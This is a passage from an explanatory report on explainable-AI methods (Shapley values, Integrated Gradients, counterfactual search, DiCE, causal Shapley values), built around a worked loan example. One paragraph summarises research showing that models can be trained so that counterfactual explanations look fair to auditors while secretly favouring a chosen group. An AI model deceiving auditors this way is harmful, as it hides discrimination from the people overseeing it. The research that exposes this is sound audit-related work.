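SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of all zeros, which was the average input for the tables, than with one that set every feature to its minimum. Predicting this would have required further knowledge of the model.

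Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME. All three examine the model near the input, and both tasks concern its behaviour there. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the neighbourhood is small enough. They suggest that networks trained on tabular data may also be simple enough for the gradient to describe them over a wider range.

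On images, every method was close to guessing, but the experiment treated single pixels as features. People usually look for highlighted regions, such as the snow behind a husky, and a method could be useful for that without predicting the effect of one pixel. The results for tables are more worrying, because an applicant could easily ask which way to change one number.

### Querying the model or choosing a simpler one

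Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users who know what they want to find out test it by running the model, instead of inferring the answer from an attribution. To find out whether a small raise would increase an applicant's score, a bank can enter a slightly higher income. To check whether the model is sensitive to a feature anywhere in a range, the bank can try random values from that range.

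Random trials work reliably if the output cannot change faster than a known rate. Any large change then also affects a stretch of nearby values, so the trials are likely to find it. A few trials may be enough for a single feature, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to detect whether changing the pixels in a ten-pixel watermark by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect this with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms.

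Direct queries also require the user to ask a precise question first, so they cannot fully replace attribution for someone who has no idea what a model might be doing. A sensible compromise is to use attribution to find suspicious features, then change those features and see whether the output changes.

Another option is to restrict the class of models. The theorem does not apply to linear models, and standard attribution methods do recover how a linear model's output responds to each feature, but such a model may predict less accurately. Limiting how fast the output can change is not enough, because the theorem still holds for piecewise linear models with such a limit, and the counterexamples of Létoffé and colleagues include models of this type. Even a linear model does not solve the next problem, which arises when features carry the same information.

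### Equally good models with opposite rankings

In the bank's records, savings always equal one tenth of income. The bank could therefore replace its formula with either of two others and get the same score for every applicant on record. The attributions, measured from the average applicant, would be very different:

| Formula | Applicant's score | Income's attribution | Savings' attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
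| income + 5 × savings | 60 | −10 | −5 |
| 1.5 × income | 60 | −15 | 0 |
| 15 × savings | 60 | 0 | −15 |

If several formulas fit a bank's records equally well, training might produce any of them. Each formula has its own attributions, which are correct for that formula. But an applicant who is told that income was the main reason for a refusal might be told, after the bank retrains its model, that the main reason was savings.

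In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) turn this observation into a theorem about three properties of an importance ranking. A faithful ranking puts features in the same order as the model's own attributions. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, which differs from the completeness of SHAP. Their "faithful" is also narrower than faithfulness in general, because a ranking can match the attributions even when they misdescribe the model.

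Under the theorem, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two models' attributions put a pair of correlated features, such as income and savings, in opposite orders. This is because a complete ranking must choose an order, for example income above savings, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The ranking then contradicts the attributions of the model that ranks savings higher, so it is not faithful.

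Caraker and colleagues checked this argument in Lean, a programming language with software that verifies proofs. The core theorem assumes only that models with opposite rankings exist, so the important question is when such models exist.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when the data and the class of models treat two features symmetrically, any model that favours one feature has an equally accurate mirror image that favours the other. This does not by itself mean that ordinary training produces both models. They argue that random training methods always do so for features in the same correlated group, but acknowledge that one step of this argument is informal.

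They also explain how opposite rankings arise in gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. If the first tree uses income, it captures most of what income and savings have in common, so later trees are less likely to use savings. Under idealised assumptions, the favoured feature's attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. Lean verifies that this formula follows from the assumptions, but not that real software satisfies them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives 5.3. When Caraker and colleagues counted how often real models used each feature, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

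### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked features by the average size of their SHAP values and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one such pair, more than 10% of the models reversed the order. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

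The paper's introduction describes this as the "most important feature" changing in 68% of datasets, which is more than the survey measured. A dataset counted as unstable if it had even one unstable pair of features, including a pair near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could change places, which helps to explain why 40 of the 43 datasets with at least 20 features were unstable, compared with 12 of the 34 smaller ones.

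Correlation between features does not by itself make a ranking unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 real loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs and no instability.

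They also separated the effect of retraining from that of rerunning the explainer. On the breast cancer data, they explained a single neural network 20 times with different random samples for Kernel SHAP, and 11% of feature pairs were unstable. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87% were unstable. Using more samples would make the explainer more consistent but would not remove most of the instability.

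Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income and trained 25 models on them. Of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason from at least one of the models. The data were artificial and designed to produce such disagreement, so this percentage is not an estimate for real lenders. But the result shows that instability can affect the explanations individuals receive, as well as average rankings.

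### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models and averaging the size of their SHAP values, a method they call DASH. In the loan example, averaging across the formulas 1.5 × income and 15 × savings would give both features an importance of 7.5. This tie is reasonable because the records contain no evidence for preferring either feature.

In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the share of reversed rankings from 18.7% to 3.7%. Training 25 models is practical for small tables but could take a great deal of computation for large neural networks. Twenty-five may also be too few, since the order of the two measures of tumour size still changed in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The paper reports no changes with 50 models, but the experiment had only 50 in total, so there was probably just one such average.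 The paper's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

Attribution scores averaged over many models also may not describe the model the bank uses. If the bank's formula is 15 × savings, an applicant's income had no effect on the refusal, and an explanation that gives income and savings equal importance is unfaithful to the bank's model. Averages are useful to a researcher who wants to know which features help predict repayment, but an applicant contesting a decision needs an explanation of the model that made it, perhaps with a warning that the reasons might differ if the model were retrained.

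Removing one of the two features would avoid both the extra training and the tie. But it would change the model and may discard useful information if the features are not exact duplicates.

### Different methods applied to the same model

Different attribution methods can also give different scores for the same model. Krishna and colleagues documented this "disagreement problem" in 2022. Some disagreement is unavoidable because methods such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values calculate different quantities.

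Newer evidence suggests that some disagreement comes from biases in the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the more recent ModernBERT, on a task with nothing to learn. In one version, each text was a random sequence of 20 full stops and commas with a random label, so neither a symbol's position nor its type carried information about the label. The trained models performed at about chance.

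Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and recorded which symbol each method ranked highest. An unbiased method would have spread its top-ranked symbols evenly over the 20 positions. But in ModernBERT, the plain gradient gave the top rank far more often to symbols near the start of the text. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but ranked full stops highest more often than commas. The patterns persisted across models trained from different random seeds, and a statistical test showed that chance alone could not explain them.

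Part of this bias may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels can still respond more strongly to some positions than to others. An attribution that showed this difference would be faithful. But the methods gave different patterns for the same trained model, so the model cannot be the only source of the bias.

Kamp and colleagues also found that the method disagreeing most with the others tended to be the most biased, both on the artificial texts and on a task with real English sentences. Running several methods and distrusting the outlier is therefore a reasonable check, although it multiplies the computation needed. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that an attribution is right. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree perfectly on networks A and B, giving income a score of 60 in both, but a user would still not know whether a small raise would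 help.

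## How do contrastive and counterfactual explanations work, and where do they fail?

Contrastive and counterfactual methods start with an alternative output and look for what separates it from the model's actual output. For example, an applicant who asks whether a small raise would have changed the bank's decision already has a different decision in mind.

### Why this rather than that?

The idea comes from philosophy. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, argues that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history, which is always too long to tell in full. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Asking why one thing happened rather than another narrows down which causes to mention. Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Wellington, because Monash University had invited him. His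 liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains doesn't explain the contrast, because it would equally have been a cause of going to Oxford.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to this account. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation was still a cause of the Melbourne visit, and it would not have been a cause of a visit to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it no longer explains why he chose Melbourne. Lipton instead proposes the Difference Condition, under which we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q to explain why P happened rather than Q. The Monash invitation therefore explains the choice only if Oxford sent none. Lipton admits that "counterpart" still needs a proper definition.

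Lipton also explains why people use foils. Many causes of a car's black smoke are also causes of the car running at all, and an owner who removed one of those might just stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more useful, because this leaves out everything the two situations share. Miller adds that people tend to ask why when something has surprised them. The foil is then what they expected, so knowing the foil helps the explainer see what the people asking have misunderstood.

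### A contrast is not always a counterfactual

Suppose the applicant's neighbour, with an income of 40 and savings of 9, got the loan. Their incomes are equal, so the contrastive explanation for why the neighbour was approved and the applicant wasn't is that the applicant had lower savings. The applicant can't tell from this how much savings they needed, since 7 would have been enough. "With an income of 55 you would have been approved" is a true counterfactual, but it doesn't explain why the two decisions differed, because the neighbour earns no more than the applicant.

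In Lipton's view, a real comparison case like the neighbour often substitutes for a counterfactual one. To learn why Smith has a disease, we would ideally compare him with himself in a world where he is healthy, but we can't observe that world, so we compare him with Jones. Anyone who can run a model can observe the counterfactual case by entering the applicant's own data with one number changed. Many methods for answering contrastive questions about models therefore search for counterfactuals.

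### Searching for the smallest change

The method of Wachter and colleagues turns the training of a model around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs are right. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a target:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the original input, x′ is the changed input and y′ is the target output. The function d measures the distance between x and x′, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises missing the target. The steps are:

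1. Pick a target and a random starting value for x′.
2. Adjust x′ to make the whole expression as small as possible for the current λ.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, increase λ and adjust x′ again.
4. Repeat from other starting points and keep the closest result, since a single search can get stuck.

The target score for the loan is 75. If the distance is the total change in thousands, the search raises only savings, because each thousand of savings adds five points and each thousand of income adds one. The best value for savings is 5 with λ = 0.01, 6.8 with λ = 0.1, and 6.98 with λ = 1, which is almost the 7 the applicant needs.

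But every combination where income + 5 × savings = 75 also reaches the threshold, and the distance measure determines which one the search returns. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of people's values from the middle value. Savings in the bank's records are always one tenth of income, so if this deviation is 10 for income, it is 1 for savings.

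| Distance measure | Nearest approved application |
|---|---|
| Sum of the changes in thousands | income 40, savings 7 |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by its typical deviation | income 55, savings 4 |
| Straight-line distance in thousands | income 40.6, savings 6.9 |
| Straight-line distance, each change divided by its typical deviation | income 52, savings 4.6 |

All four answers are true of the bank's formula. The two answers based on sums change only one feature, which makes them easier to communicate, while those based on straight-line distances change both. Nothing in the model favours one measure over another, so somebody has to decide what counts as a small change for this applicant.

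### Offering several changes

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, avoids relying on a single answer. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced it in 2020. It searches for k counterfactuals together, minimising

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

The average miss measures how far the counterfactuals fall short of the desired output. For k counterfactuals, diversity is the determinant of a k-by-k matrix whose entry for counterfactuals i and j is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

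With the scaled sum from the table, savings of 7 and savings of 7.1 are 0.1 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.17. Savings of 7 and income of 55 are 4.5 apart, which gives a diversity of 0.97, so DiCE would offer that pair rather than the first. A final step undoes any unnecessary changes. Users can also forbid changes to certain features.

The applicant now has a choice, but a larger λ₂ makes the options more varied by allowing bigger changes. Someone must still decide how many options to show and which features may vary.

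### What is present and what is missing

Dhurandhar and colleagues proposed a different division in 2018. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that would lead the model to give the same output on its own. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the output. For a handwritten 4 with an open top, the pertinent negative might be a bar across the top, which would turn it into a 9. Miller's white colouring, which would have made the crow a magpie, is also a pertinent negative.

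The method finds both with an optimisation like that of Wachter and colleagues, but one search can only keep parts of the input and the other can only add to it. The method can also use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic inputs. The autoencoder reproduces unrealistic inputs badly, so penalising its errors steers the search away from such inputs.

These definitions work well for ink on a page, where it is clear what "absent" means, but applying them to the loan again requires choosing a baseline. If an absent feature is zero, the bank refuses even an empty application, so the pertinent positive for the refusal contains no features. If an absent feature takes its average value, an income of 40 alone is enough for a refusal (40 + 25 = 65), and so are savings of 4 alone (50 + 20 = 70).

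### Scoring one output against another

Feature attribution can be made contrastive by attributing the model's score for its output minus its score for the foil. In Miller's crow example, features that support "crow" and "magpie" equally, such as the beak, then cancel out.

Contrastive explanations are especially useful for language models, which choose each next word from tens of thousands of candidates. In 2022 Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods to produce such explanations, two based on gradients and one on removing words. In one example, they explain why a model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" rather than "crying".

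To see the calculation, suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a user asks why it did not choose "is". The explainer removes one word at a time and records how far each candidate's score falls. These numbers are invented:

| Word removed | Fall in the score of "are" | Fall in the score of "is" | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| keys | 2 | −1 | 3 |
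| cabinet | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

An ordinary attribution for "are" gives "The" and "cabinet" positive scores, because both words make a verb more likely. The contrastive scores isolate the choice between plural and singular, with "keys" favouring "are" and "cabinet" favouring "is". Yin and Neubig tested their methods on sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which word should matter. The contrastive versions identified that word better than the ordinary ones.

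The result is still an attribution, though. It depends on what replaces a removed word, and a score of 3 for "keys" does not show which other word would have made the model choose "is".

### Explanations that come with a guarantee

Logic-based methods return sets of features instead of scores. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output, where "minimal" means that no feature can be dropped. Marques-Silva used these sets to define relevance. In this literature, a contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values, if changed while all the others stay fixed, can change the output.

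For the loan, the only abductive explanation is {income, savings}, since neither guarantees a refusal alone. There are two contrastive explanations, {income} and {savings}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska, Asher and Marques-Silva showed in 2020 that every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of all the contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In the loan example, {income, savings} is the smallest set that shares a member with both {income} and {savings}.

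*The Philosophy of X in XAI* (McDonnell, 2023) describes a lender's system that rejects an applicant and gives a short employment contract as the reason, but would have rejected them anyway because of their ethnicity. If either is enough for a rejection, {contract} and {ethnicity} are both abductive explanations. The only contrastive explanation is {contract, ethnicity}, because both would have to change for the applicant to be accepted. McDonnell argues that asking why the system rejected the applicant rather than accepting them exposes the discrimination, since a longer contract would not have led to acceptance. A lender could hide it by giving only the abductive explanation {contract}.

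The duality also means that a feature belongs to some abductive explanation exactly when it belongs to some contrastive one, so the set of relevant features is the same for both kinds of explanation.

Explanations with these guarantees are hard to compute for large models because a solver has to reason about every possible input, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The explanations also depend on which inputs count as possible. If nobody could have savings above 6, an income of 40 would guarantee a refusal by itself, and {savings} would no longer be a contrastive explanation. The sets contain features but no amounts, so an applicant who learns that savings could change the decision still needs a search to find the figure of 7.

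### Impossible and invisible changes

A search for the nearest input with a different output can return an input that could not exist. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. For each student, they searched for the nearest input that would produce an average prediction. When they measured nearness by plain straight-line distance, the results included race values of −0.3 and 0.9.

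Allowing only 0 or 1 for race fixed this, but other values then became absurd. For one white student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. When distance was measured as the sum of scaled changes, the search left the grade average alone and raised the exam score to 34.9.

Later methods add constraints. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) gives a general form in which the search minimises the cost of the change, provided that the change is feasible and the new input is plausible, which usually means close to real data. On the bank's records, where savings always equal one tenth of income, the plausibility constraint would rule out both "savings of 7" and "income of 55". The nearest approved application that keeps this ratio has an income of 50 and savings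 of 5.

That answer isn't always better, even though it looks more realistic. Wachter and colleagues defend changing one variable at a time partly because people may want to check their data for mistakes. If a clerk typed 4 instead of 7 for the applicant's savings, the useful counterfactual corrects savings and leaves income at 40, even if that combination is unusual. An applicant planning for the future needs a causal model instead, as the example of the raise showed.

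Counterfactual explanations work less well for images. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, often by changing many pixels so little that a person sees no difference. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that DeepFool, a method for constructing them, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, so it computes "a counterfactual by a different name". Such a counterfactual is perfectly faithful, because the model does give the altered image the other label, but a person can learn almost nothing from it. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

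### Manipulation and hidden assumptions

Because many counterfactuals are available, whoever controls the model or the search can influence which ones people see. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* demonstrates this with models trained to deceive. On ordinary inputs, the counterfactuals make the model look fair to an auditor. If the input is first altered slightly, the search finds much smaller changes that would lead to approval, and the model's designer can reserve this advantage for members of a chosen group. The attack works because a search that improves its answer step by step can reach very different counterfactuals from almost identical starting points.

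An honest lender can also mislead people through its choice of which features may change. Useful advice has to leave out features people can't change, such as age and race, but one of them may have been decisive. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, therefore separates recourse from understanding. A list of feasible changes can be good advice and still omit the main reason for the decision. The remedy is to run the search twice, once with only the features a person can change and once with all of them.

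Even an unrestricted search can miss discrimination. In the law school example, under the scaled sum of changes, the counterfactuals for black students included becoming white, which is evidence that the network used race, but the counterfactuals for white students did not change race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual does not show that it was irrelevant.

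König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, share Avasarala and colleagues' concern that advice can stop working once many people follow it. Fokkema, Garreau and Erven (2024), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, go further and conclude from theory and experiments that recourse as currently conceived is "not reliably beneficial" and may do harm across a whole system.

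### Does a counterfactual explain why?

White and d'Avila Garcez object to the basic idea of explaining a decision with a counterfactual. In their example, a bank rejects Mr Jones, who earns $32,000, but would have approved him if he earned $35,000. The model might respond gradually to income, or ignore it until it reaches exactly $35,000. It might also have approved him at $34,000 if he had enrolled on an MBA. The same counterfactual is true in each case, so it cannot show him how the model works.

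White and d'Avila Garcez take their standard from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation needs both particular counterfactuals and a general relationship that still holds when someone intervenes on the cause. In our loan example, that relationship is the formula, which the applicant could use to work out every counterfactual in this section. For black boxes, their method, CLEAR, fits an equation to the model's behaviour near the input and checks it against real counterfactuals. In one example, a network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's status to married raised this to 0.57, whereas CLEAR's equation predicted 0.61. CLEAR reports the difference of 0.04 as an error.

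A single counterfactual is a very incomplete explanation, but it does explain something. The statement "With savings of 7, the bank would have approved" identifies savings as a direct cause of the refusal in Woodward's sense, because changing savings alone would have changed the decision. The statement is also exactly true, while a fitted equation often isn't, and an applicant can use it without understanding any formula. Wachter and colleagues deliberately limited counterfactuals to the minimum information needed to alter a decision, so these explanations are more useful to an applicant than to an engineer who has to judge whether the model is sound.

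### Why useful advice cannot always vary smoothly

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no method can always both give nearly identical advice to people with nearly identical applications and give everyone advice that works.

Their example of the problem is an automatic check on profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card. The check accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness, specifically if b² is at least 100, where b is the brightness of the background minus that of the person. The user can make the background lighter or darker by up to 12.

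- At b = −5, the user has to darken the background by 5, because lightening it enough would take a change of 15.
- At b = 5, the user has to lighten it by 5, for the same reason.
- At b = 0, a change of 10 in either direction works.

The advice can be written as a number that is negative for "darken" and positive for "lighten". It must be negative at −5 and positive at 5, so if it changes without jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between. Advice of zero doesn't tell the user how to change a picture that the check rejects, even though a solution is within reach.

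Fokkema and colleagues call a method recourse sensitive if its explanation points towards a reachable change that satisfies the user whenever one exists. They call a method robust if its explanations change continuously with the input. This differs from stability, which concerns reruns and retraining. Their theorem covers any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, is achievable, and is not already met. For each such goal, if the possible inputs include a line longer than the greatest distance the user can move, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

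The theorem applies to both attributions and counterfactuals, because a counterfactual is also a list of numbers, one for the change in each feature. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues excluded counterfactuals because it required completeness. Integrated Gradients always varies continuously, so for some models it must fail to give recourse. A search for the nearest counterfactual always finds recourse when it is within reach, so its recommendation must sometimes jump. For example, the recommendation changes from darkening the background by 9.9 at b = −0.1 to lightening it by 9.9 at b = 0.1.

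Fokkema and colleagues also ran LIME, SHAP and gradient methods on rejected pictures. For one picture, each method gave all the pixels the same score. A user who followed such an explanation would lighten or darken the whole picture evenly, leaving the contrast unchanged.

The theorem shows only that some models cause this conflict. The bank's formula avoids it because the approved applications all lie on one side of a straight line. Each refused applicant therefore has a single nearest approved application by straight-line distance, and it moves smoothly as the applicant's details change. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the same holds whenever the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them never leaves the set. The accepted pictures don't form a convex set because they lie on both sides of a gap. Adding just one squared term to a linear model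 can create such a gap, so neural networks and decision trees will often have them.

When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, since advice that doesn't work defeats its purpose. The loss is tolerable in the picture example because either instruction works for both users near b = 0, so the jump makes the advice arbitrary but not wrong. Jumps still matter even though the exact points where they occur may take up no volume among the possible inputs, because everyone close to such a point has a near neighbour who gets very different advice.

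Another approach is to explain the decision more abstractly. "Increase the contrast" is the right advice for every rejected picture, although the user then has to work out how. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest returning a set of possible changes, so that users on both sides of b = 0 would see both "darken" and "lighten". This makes robustness easier to achieve but does not guarantee it, because a change can still disappear from the set. Once b passes 2, darkening the background enough takes a change of more than 12, and a set limited to what the user can do would suddenly lose that option.

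## What changes when the explainer knows how the inputs cause one another?

In the bank's records, people with lower incomes also have lower savings. An explainer that is given the cause of this link can attribute a refusal differently to income and savings, and give the applicant better advice. If the cause it is given is wrong, the advice can be worse than if the explainer had ignored the link.

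### What to assume about an unknown feature

Shapley-based attribution needs the model's average output when only some features are known. Suppose we know an applicant's income is 40 but not their savings. We could fill in the average savings of all applicants, which is 5, or the average savings of applicants who earn 40, which is 4. We could also ask what the applicant's savings would be if someone set their income to 40, which depends on whether income affects savings.

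These options correspond to three value functions. Here f is the model, S is the set of known features, x_S is their values, and E means an average:

- **Independent:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where the unknown features X_rest vary as they do in the whole population.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average over people who share the known values.
- **Causal:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the average after an intervention sets the known features to those values.

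Asymmetric Shapley values use the conditional average but reveal causes before their effects. If income causes savings, the four methods explain the refusal as follows:

| Method | Average score, only income known | Average score, only savings known | Income's attribution | Savings' attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 + 5 × 5 = 65 | 50 + 5 × 4 = 70 | −10 | −5 |
| Conditional | 40 + 5 × 4 = 60 | 40 + 5 × 4 = 60 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
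| Causal | 40 + 5 × 4 = 60 | 50 + 5 × 4 = 70 | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| Asymmetric, income first | 40 + 5 × 4 = 60 | not needed | −15 | 0 |

Every method starts from 75 with nothing known and ends at 60 with both features known, so each pair of attributions sums to −15. With conditional averaging, whichever feature comes first lowers the average by the full 15 points, because either one reveals the other. With causal averaging, income lowers the average by 15 if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second. Savings lower it by only 5 if they come first, since setting someone's savings does not change their income, and by nothing if they come second.

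Independent averaging shows how the bank's formula uses each number. Conditional averaging shows how much each number would help someone guess the score. Causal averaging shows what setting each feature would do, including its effects on other features. The asymmetric values show how much income accounts for by itself and how much savings add once income is known.

### True to the model or true to the data

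Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages and used independent ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should have been defined with independent averages. They distinguish a program's inputs from the real features that those inputs record. A real raise may increase someone's savings, but typing a higher income into the bank's software doesn't change the savings field. On this view, independent averaging is already causal, because it describes interventions on the program. Many papers and tools therefore call it "interventional", a name that makes it easy to confuse with the causal value function above.

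Their main objection to conditional averaging is that it can credit a feature the model never uses. Suppose the bank's formula were 1.5 × income. An applicant's savings of 4 would still imply an income of 40, which would lower the average score from 75 to 60, so savings would get an attribution of −7.5. An applicant contesting the decision might then waste time disputing a savings figure that played no part in it.

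But independent averaging can involve running the model on inputs that describe people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which the averaging can combine "never married" with "husband". Nothing in training makes the model's outputs for such inputs sensible, yet those outputs affect the attribution.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between independent and conditional averaging should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the rankings from independent averaging than when they used those from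 conditional averaging. This is good evidence that the independent rankings describe the model better, but weak evidence that they give applicants better advice, because the test reset each feature without letting the others change in response, which is what independent averaging assumes.

Conditional averaging did better when the aim was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the rest. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. Another solution was to fit an elastic net, a linear model that itself spreads weight over correlated features.

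Conditional averaging can also help auditors find proxies. One mortality model did not use body mass index, but conditional averaging still gave the index credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. An auditor could check whether a sensitive feature that a lender had removed still receives credit in the same way. But conditional averages do not show why two features are correlated, so they cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it.

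### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the causal value function to make this distinction, and also splits each attribution into a direct and an indirect part. Income's −12.5 is the sum of a direct −10 and an indirect −2.5 through savings, while savings' −2.5 is entirely direct.

The causal explanation at the start of this report attributed all 15 points to income. Causal Shapley values attribute fewer points to income because they average over both orders of income and savings. When savings come first, an intervention fixes them at 4, so income can no longer affect them and is credited only with its direct effect.

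Heskes and colleagues illustrate causal Shapley values with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 degrees and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals. Independent averaging attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and season affects temperature. Causal Shapley values credited both season and temperature, and they explained the two days differently. Heskes and colleagues left it to future studies to test whether users find such explanations more helpful.

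Asymmetric Shapley values gave most of the credit to season. Frye and colleagues obtain them by dropping Shapley's symmetry axiom, which requires equal scores for features that contribute equally in every combination. They then average only over feature orders in which known causes come before their effects. The user needn't know the whole causal graph. For a network that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, Frye and colleagues assumed only that age, sex, native country and race came before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helped predict later features such as occupation and working hours.

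The user can also put effects before causes, which in the loan example gives savings −15 and income 0. Both versions describe the same model and the same causal graph, so the user has to decide whether to emphasise root causes or immediate ones.

Heskes and colleagues point out another weakness of asymmetric Shapley values: adding a causal arrow with a strength of zero can change them, even though the data and the model stay the same. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two yes-or-no features differ and 0 when they match, and all four combinations are equally likely. Knowing one feature alone leaves the average output at 1/2, so the whole change comes from the feature revealed second. When the output is 1, ordinary and causal Shapley values are 1/4 for each feature. If the user adds a zero-strength arrow between the features, the asymmetric values become 0 for the supposed cause and 1/2 for the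 supposed effect. Asymmetric values are therefore most suitable when the order is clear, for example because one event happened before another.

### Attributions for one individual

Causal Shapley values describe what an intervention does on average, but a particular person may be an exception. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a flu shot that never causes flu and usually prevents it. 10% of people get the shot, which cuts their chance of flu from 91% to 1%. Alice had the shot and caught flu anyway. Causal Shapley values give the shot a score of −0.81 because it greatly reduces the average risk. But it made no difference for Alice, because a shot that never causes flu can't have caused hers, so she would have caught it without the shot too.

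Counterfactual Shapley values give the shot a score of 0. The method keeps the outside factors that fit what happened to Alice, replaces some of her features with values from the general population, and calculates how the outcome would have changed. It averages these changes over all orders of the features, as other Shapley methods do. For the loan, it gives −12.5 and −2.5, the same as causal Shapley values, because the loan equations allow no individual exceptions.

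Lee and colleagues prove that their values have three properties:

- A feature scores zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation that fits the observations.
- Apart from rare coincidences, a feature gets a non-zero score whenever any method with the previous property would give it one.
- An unusual cause scores higher than a common one with the same positive effect.

The coincidences happen when effects cancel out. Suppose the bank's formula were 5 × savings − 0.25 × income. An extra thousand of income would lower the score by 0.25 directly but raise it by 0.5 through savings. The net effect is +0.25 if savings follow income and −0.25 if savings are already fixed, so income's average effect is zero even though income changes the score in both cases. Lee and colleagues suggest also reporting how much the effects vary.

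A more serious limitation is that counterfactual Shapley values are hard to calculate from data. Lee and colleagues prove that when all variables are yes-or-no, observational data alone give no information about any of these values. In an experiment with coloured digits, they could calculate only a range for each value, even with data from interventions. The images of zeros in that dataset were white, so changing the hue could not affect them. Causal Shapley values wrongly gave hue some credit on those images. The range for its counterfactual Shapley value always included 0, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than a score of 0.

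### Recourse through interventions

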